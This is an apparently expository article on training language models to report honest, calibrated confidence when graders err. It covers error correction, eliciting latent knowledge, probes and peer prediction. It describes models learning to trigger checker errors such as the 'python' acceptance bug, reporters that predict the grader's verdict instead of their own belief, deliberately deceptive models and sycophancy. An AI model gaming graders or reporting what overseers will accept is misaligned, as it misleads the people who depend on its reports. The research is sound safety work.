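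The correction makes training noisier, because it multiplies the gap between the scores for accepted and rejected answers by 1/(1 − a − b). If both error rates are 40%, the gap is five times as large. If they add up to 100%, the verdicts contain no information and no correction is possible. Developers also have to find out the error rates, and *Replication Markets* (2020) describes this as the remaining challenge for the method.

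### Errors the model can predict or cause

The correction assumes that the judge has a single error rate for all wrong answers and a single error rate for all right ones. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer, 80% of fluently written wrong answers, and no other wrong answers. If half of the wrong answers are fluent, the judge accepts 40% of wrong answers on average. If a fluent answer and a clumsy one each have a 50% chance of being right, the judge will accept the fluent one with 90% probability and the clumsy one with 50% probability. Correcting with the average rate leads the AI system to report 83% for the fluent answer and 17% for the clumsy one, when it should report 50% for both.

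The log score can fail even more badly here. If the clumsy answer had only a 30% chance of being right, its corrected expected score would rise without limit as the reported probability approached 0. A developer could solve the problem by using separate error rates for fluent and clumsy answers, but only if they knew about the pattern.

A grader's errors can vary with the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without an answer key that rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. It also accepted 32% of wrong answers from weaker models and 83% from stronger ones. An error rate measured early in training can therefore be badly out of date by the end, as the model improves.

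When the reward also trains the answers, the model can learn to trigger grader errors. In one controlled experiment in the survey, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors. Confidence reports trained on that checker's verdicts would be close to 100% and look well calibrated. The correction would fail too, because *a* would be close to 1 and the formula would divide by almost zero. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also found that some errors drove the rate of wrongly accepted answers close to 1 during training, and concludes that a grader's average error rate does not predict its effect. Freezing the answers, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did, prevents the reward from teaching a model to trigger errors, but the model can still learn to predict them.

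Grading errors also distort tests of calibration. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with adjusted versions chosen using exact match. This grading method accepts an answer only if its wording matches a reference, and it rejected 42% of the right answers. Under exact match, the adjusted confidences had a Brier score 0.239 better than the stated ones, but 0.103 worse when people graded the same 141 answers. The formula explains the direction of the error, because with b = 0.42 the best report for a certainly right answer is only 58%. In a second sample graded by people, the adjusted confidences were only 0.017 worse, which could be chance.

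Sometimes human graders disagree because the question has no single right answer. If 60% of people would call each comment in a set offensive, a majority vote labels them all offensive, and the log score elicits a report near 100%. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that confidence fitted to majority votes can look well calibrated while misrepresenting how people's judgements are spread. Using one person's label for each item worked as well as using the full spread of labels. Gibbs' inequality predicts this, because a randomly chosen person in the example above would say "offensive" 60% of the time.

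### An honest reporter and a predictor of the grader

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its developers cannot observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

Here, an answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the answer the system considers most likely given what it has observed. A football referee who trusts the linesmen and repeats their mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful.

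Their main example is an AI weather reporter that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers have the same measurements, so they can check an answer about the temperature but not one about whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. The system may be able to infer sunshine from the measurements, but its reward cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone.

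Rewarding truth also rewards honesty if the grader is always right. A system that earns 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one maximises its expected reward by giving the answer it considers most likely to be true. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a system's honest answers are always true if its observations settle the question and it is capable enough to draw the right conclusion.

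If the grader makes predictable errors during training, every system that maximises its reward will sometimes give the answer it expects the grader to accept instead of the one it believes. Unpredictable errors may leave the incentive for honesty intact.

The impossibility theorem concerns a more favourable case, in which every verdict during training is correct but the grader would make mistakes on some questions outside training. The proof compares a system that gives its own best guess with one that gives the answer it predicts the grader would accept. Because the grader is right about every training question, the two systems give the same answers in training and earn the same rewards. A training method that selects systems only by their rewards may produce either one, so feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system.

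The systems in the proof give single answers, but the argument also applies to confidence reports. Suppose developers train a model to judge short programs, where an engineer catches every bug, and then ask it about a long program. The model gives the long program a 40% chance of being correct, and the engineer would approve every correct long program and 90% of faulty ones. An honest model reports 40%, while a model that predicts the engineer's verdict reports 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 94%. The two models' reports on the short programs were identical, so no scoring rule could have given them different scores.

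The theorem shows that dishonest generalisation is possible, but not that it is likely. The same is true of errors in any skill learned from examples. Correct answers to three-digit sums do not guarantee correct answers to longer ones, yet a model may still have learned to add. What a model learns depends on which rule is easier to learn in training. Predicting the grader may be harder than answering honestly, because it requires knowing the grader's mistakes as well as the subject, or it may be easier, because pretraining has already taught the model to predict what people write.

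Transfer tests provide little evidence on this point. The model that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on trivia could partly separate right from wrong answers to medical questions, but those questions also had an answer key. Measuring calibration requires known answers. Researchers can approximate the case where the grader cannot check answers by training with a weak grader on easy questions and keeping a reliable answer key for hard ones.

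The theorem also does not rule out training that uses more than a model's behaviour. Developers could examine the model's internal activations and reward reports that match what they find, if the activations contain something that counts as a belief.

### Whether there is a belief to report

Some philosophers identify beliefs with internal representations, others with dispositions to behave in certain ways. Friedl and colleagues represent a system's beliefs as a causal model of the world, without claiming that the system has a mind. Experiments can address the narrower question of whether an AI system computes an estimate of its own correctness that determines the confidence it states.

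*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such an estimate, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers showed the model a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier and asked for its confidence. The estimate appeared in the activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model had to state its confidence. When the researchers replaced those activations with ones from an answer the model was unsure of, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed.

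The estimate was also more than a summary of token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. These results are good evidence that the stated confidence reflects something the model has already computed, but they do not show that the estimate is especially accurate. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

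*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined the same model's activations just before it answered multiple-choice questions. Probes of these activations explained 39% of the variation in the model's stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a confidence measure based on token probabilities. The paper concludes that both measures lose some of the information in the model's internal state. But the activations predicted correctness only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59), so they did not contain an accurate judgement that the model did not report.

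Other models have shown a wider gap between internal and stated confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that reads images, on pictures degraded in various ways. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, including one where it was right 22% of the time. An internal measure of confidence in the same predictions separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.99.

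An internal signal can also be accurate about something other than the answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. Probes detected the planted error almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting whether it would make the final answer wrong. The models' stated confidence took only two values, and answers given the higher value were wrong about as often as those given the lower one.

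A model's belief in an answer could also be defined as the share of its repeated samples that agree with that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence this way in base models. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) generated 20 answers to each question to estimate how reliably the model knew the correct one, which made it possible to separate general difficulty with a question from doubt about a particular answer. A model writing one answer cannot observe what share of its other answers would agree, although it may be able to estimate it.

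These measures can differ. A model might state 90% confidence in an answer while a probe gives 70% and 60% of the model's repeated answers agree. Gibbs' inequality assumes a single p and does not determine which of these numbers is the model's belief.

Probes do not solve the problem that Friedl and colleagues identified. Developers have to fit a probe to answers whose correctness they know. On those answers, a signal that the answer is true and a signal that the grader would accept it may be identical, so a probe that works on short programs could be tracking either one.

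### Checking answers against one another

Developers can test some reports without knowing the right answer, because probabilities have to fit together. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a program is correct and, when asked separately, a 70% chance that it contains an error. The two should add up to 100%. Lowering the reports to 55% and 45% would improve the total log score whatever the truth:

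| | Reports of 80% and 70% | Reports of 55% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Total log score if the program is correct | −1.427 | −1.196 |
| Total log score if it contains an error | −1.966 | −1.597 |

The developer therefore knows that the original reports were flawed without finding out whether the program works. Consistent reports can still be wrong. A model that predicts the engineer's verdict could report 94% and 6% and pass the test. Checking whether repeated answers agree has the same weakness, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

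Peer prediction replaces the missing outcome with another participant's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. An "expert" model, which can be small and weak, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert reads earns

ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading).

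A participant's reward is the change in the expert's log score for predicting the other participant's answer. If reading the first participant's answer raises the probability the expert gave to the other's actual answer from 20% to 50%, the first participant earns 0.916. If it lowers that probability from 20% to 10%, the first participant loses 0.693.

Under the method's assumptions, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning no participant can gain by lying while everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The proof assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version of the result for large, varied groups whose starting beliefs differ.

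They tested the method on about 37,000 questions in 85 subjects. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

In another test, they measured how closely three kinds of score correlated with whether answers were actually right. The columns give the size of the expert or judge:

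| Scoring method | 135 million | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Consistency | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Judge's verdict | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, so their relative sizes matter more than their absolute sizes. Peer prediction did best with a small expert, but with the largest one it tended to score wrong answers higher. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert on questions with known answers, which again requires some grading. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 across mathematics topics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

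The equilibrium result gives little protection when many participants lie. In one experiment with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. The scoring was more resistant to deception with a smaller expert. Liu and Chen note that peer prediction generally has dishonest equilibria too, and that in earlier experiments people reached those more often than the honest one.

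Liu and Chen's own method makes honesty the best strategy whatever the others do, as long as each participant uses the same strategy on every task and the others' reports contain some information. It treats another participant as an unreliable grader, estimates that grader's error rates from how often two or three participants agree, and applies the correction described earlier. The designer still has to know whether "yes" or "no" is the more common true answer. Without knowing this, the designer cannot distinguish an honest group from one in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe.

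A related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, rewards answers that are more common than participants predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used it to make a model less likely to adopt a user's mistaken opinion. The participants were several responses from the same model to one true-or-false question. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of the share of other responses that would answer "true". If 60% of the responses gave an answer and the average prediction for that answer was 50%, each response with that answer earned ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182. A separate score rewarded accurate predictions.

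After training without access to correct answers, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The theory may not explain this success, because a simpler method that asks for no predictions had the same effect, while two variants that also have an honest equilibrium did not. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from the extra reward for rarer answers. They also point out that the method targets the model's own belief, which may be false.

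All these methods work best when participants make different mistakes. Liu and Chen assume that, for a given true answer, one participant's error does not make another's more likely. This assumption often fails for language models. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If every participant had learned to predict the engineer's verdict, they would all approve the same faulty long programs, and each one's answer would help to predict the others'.
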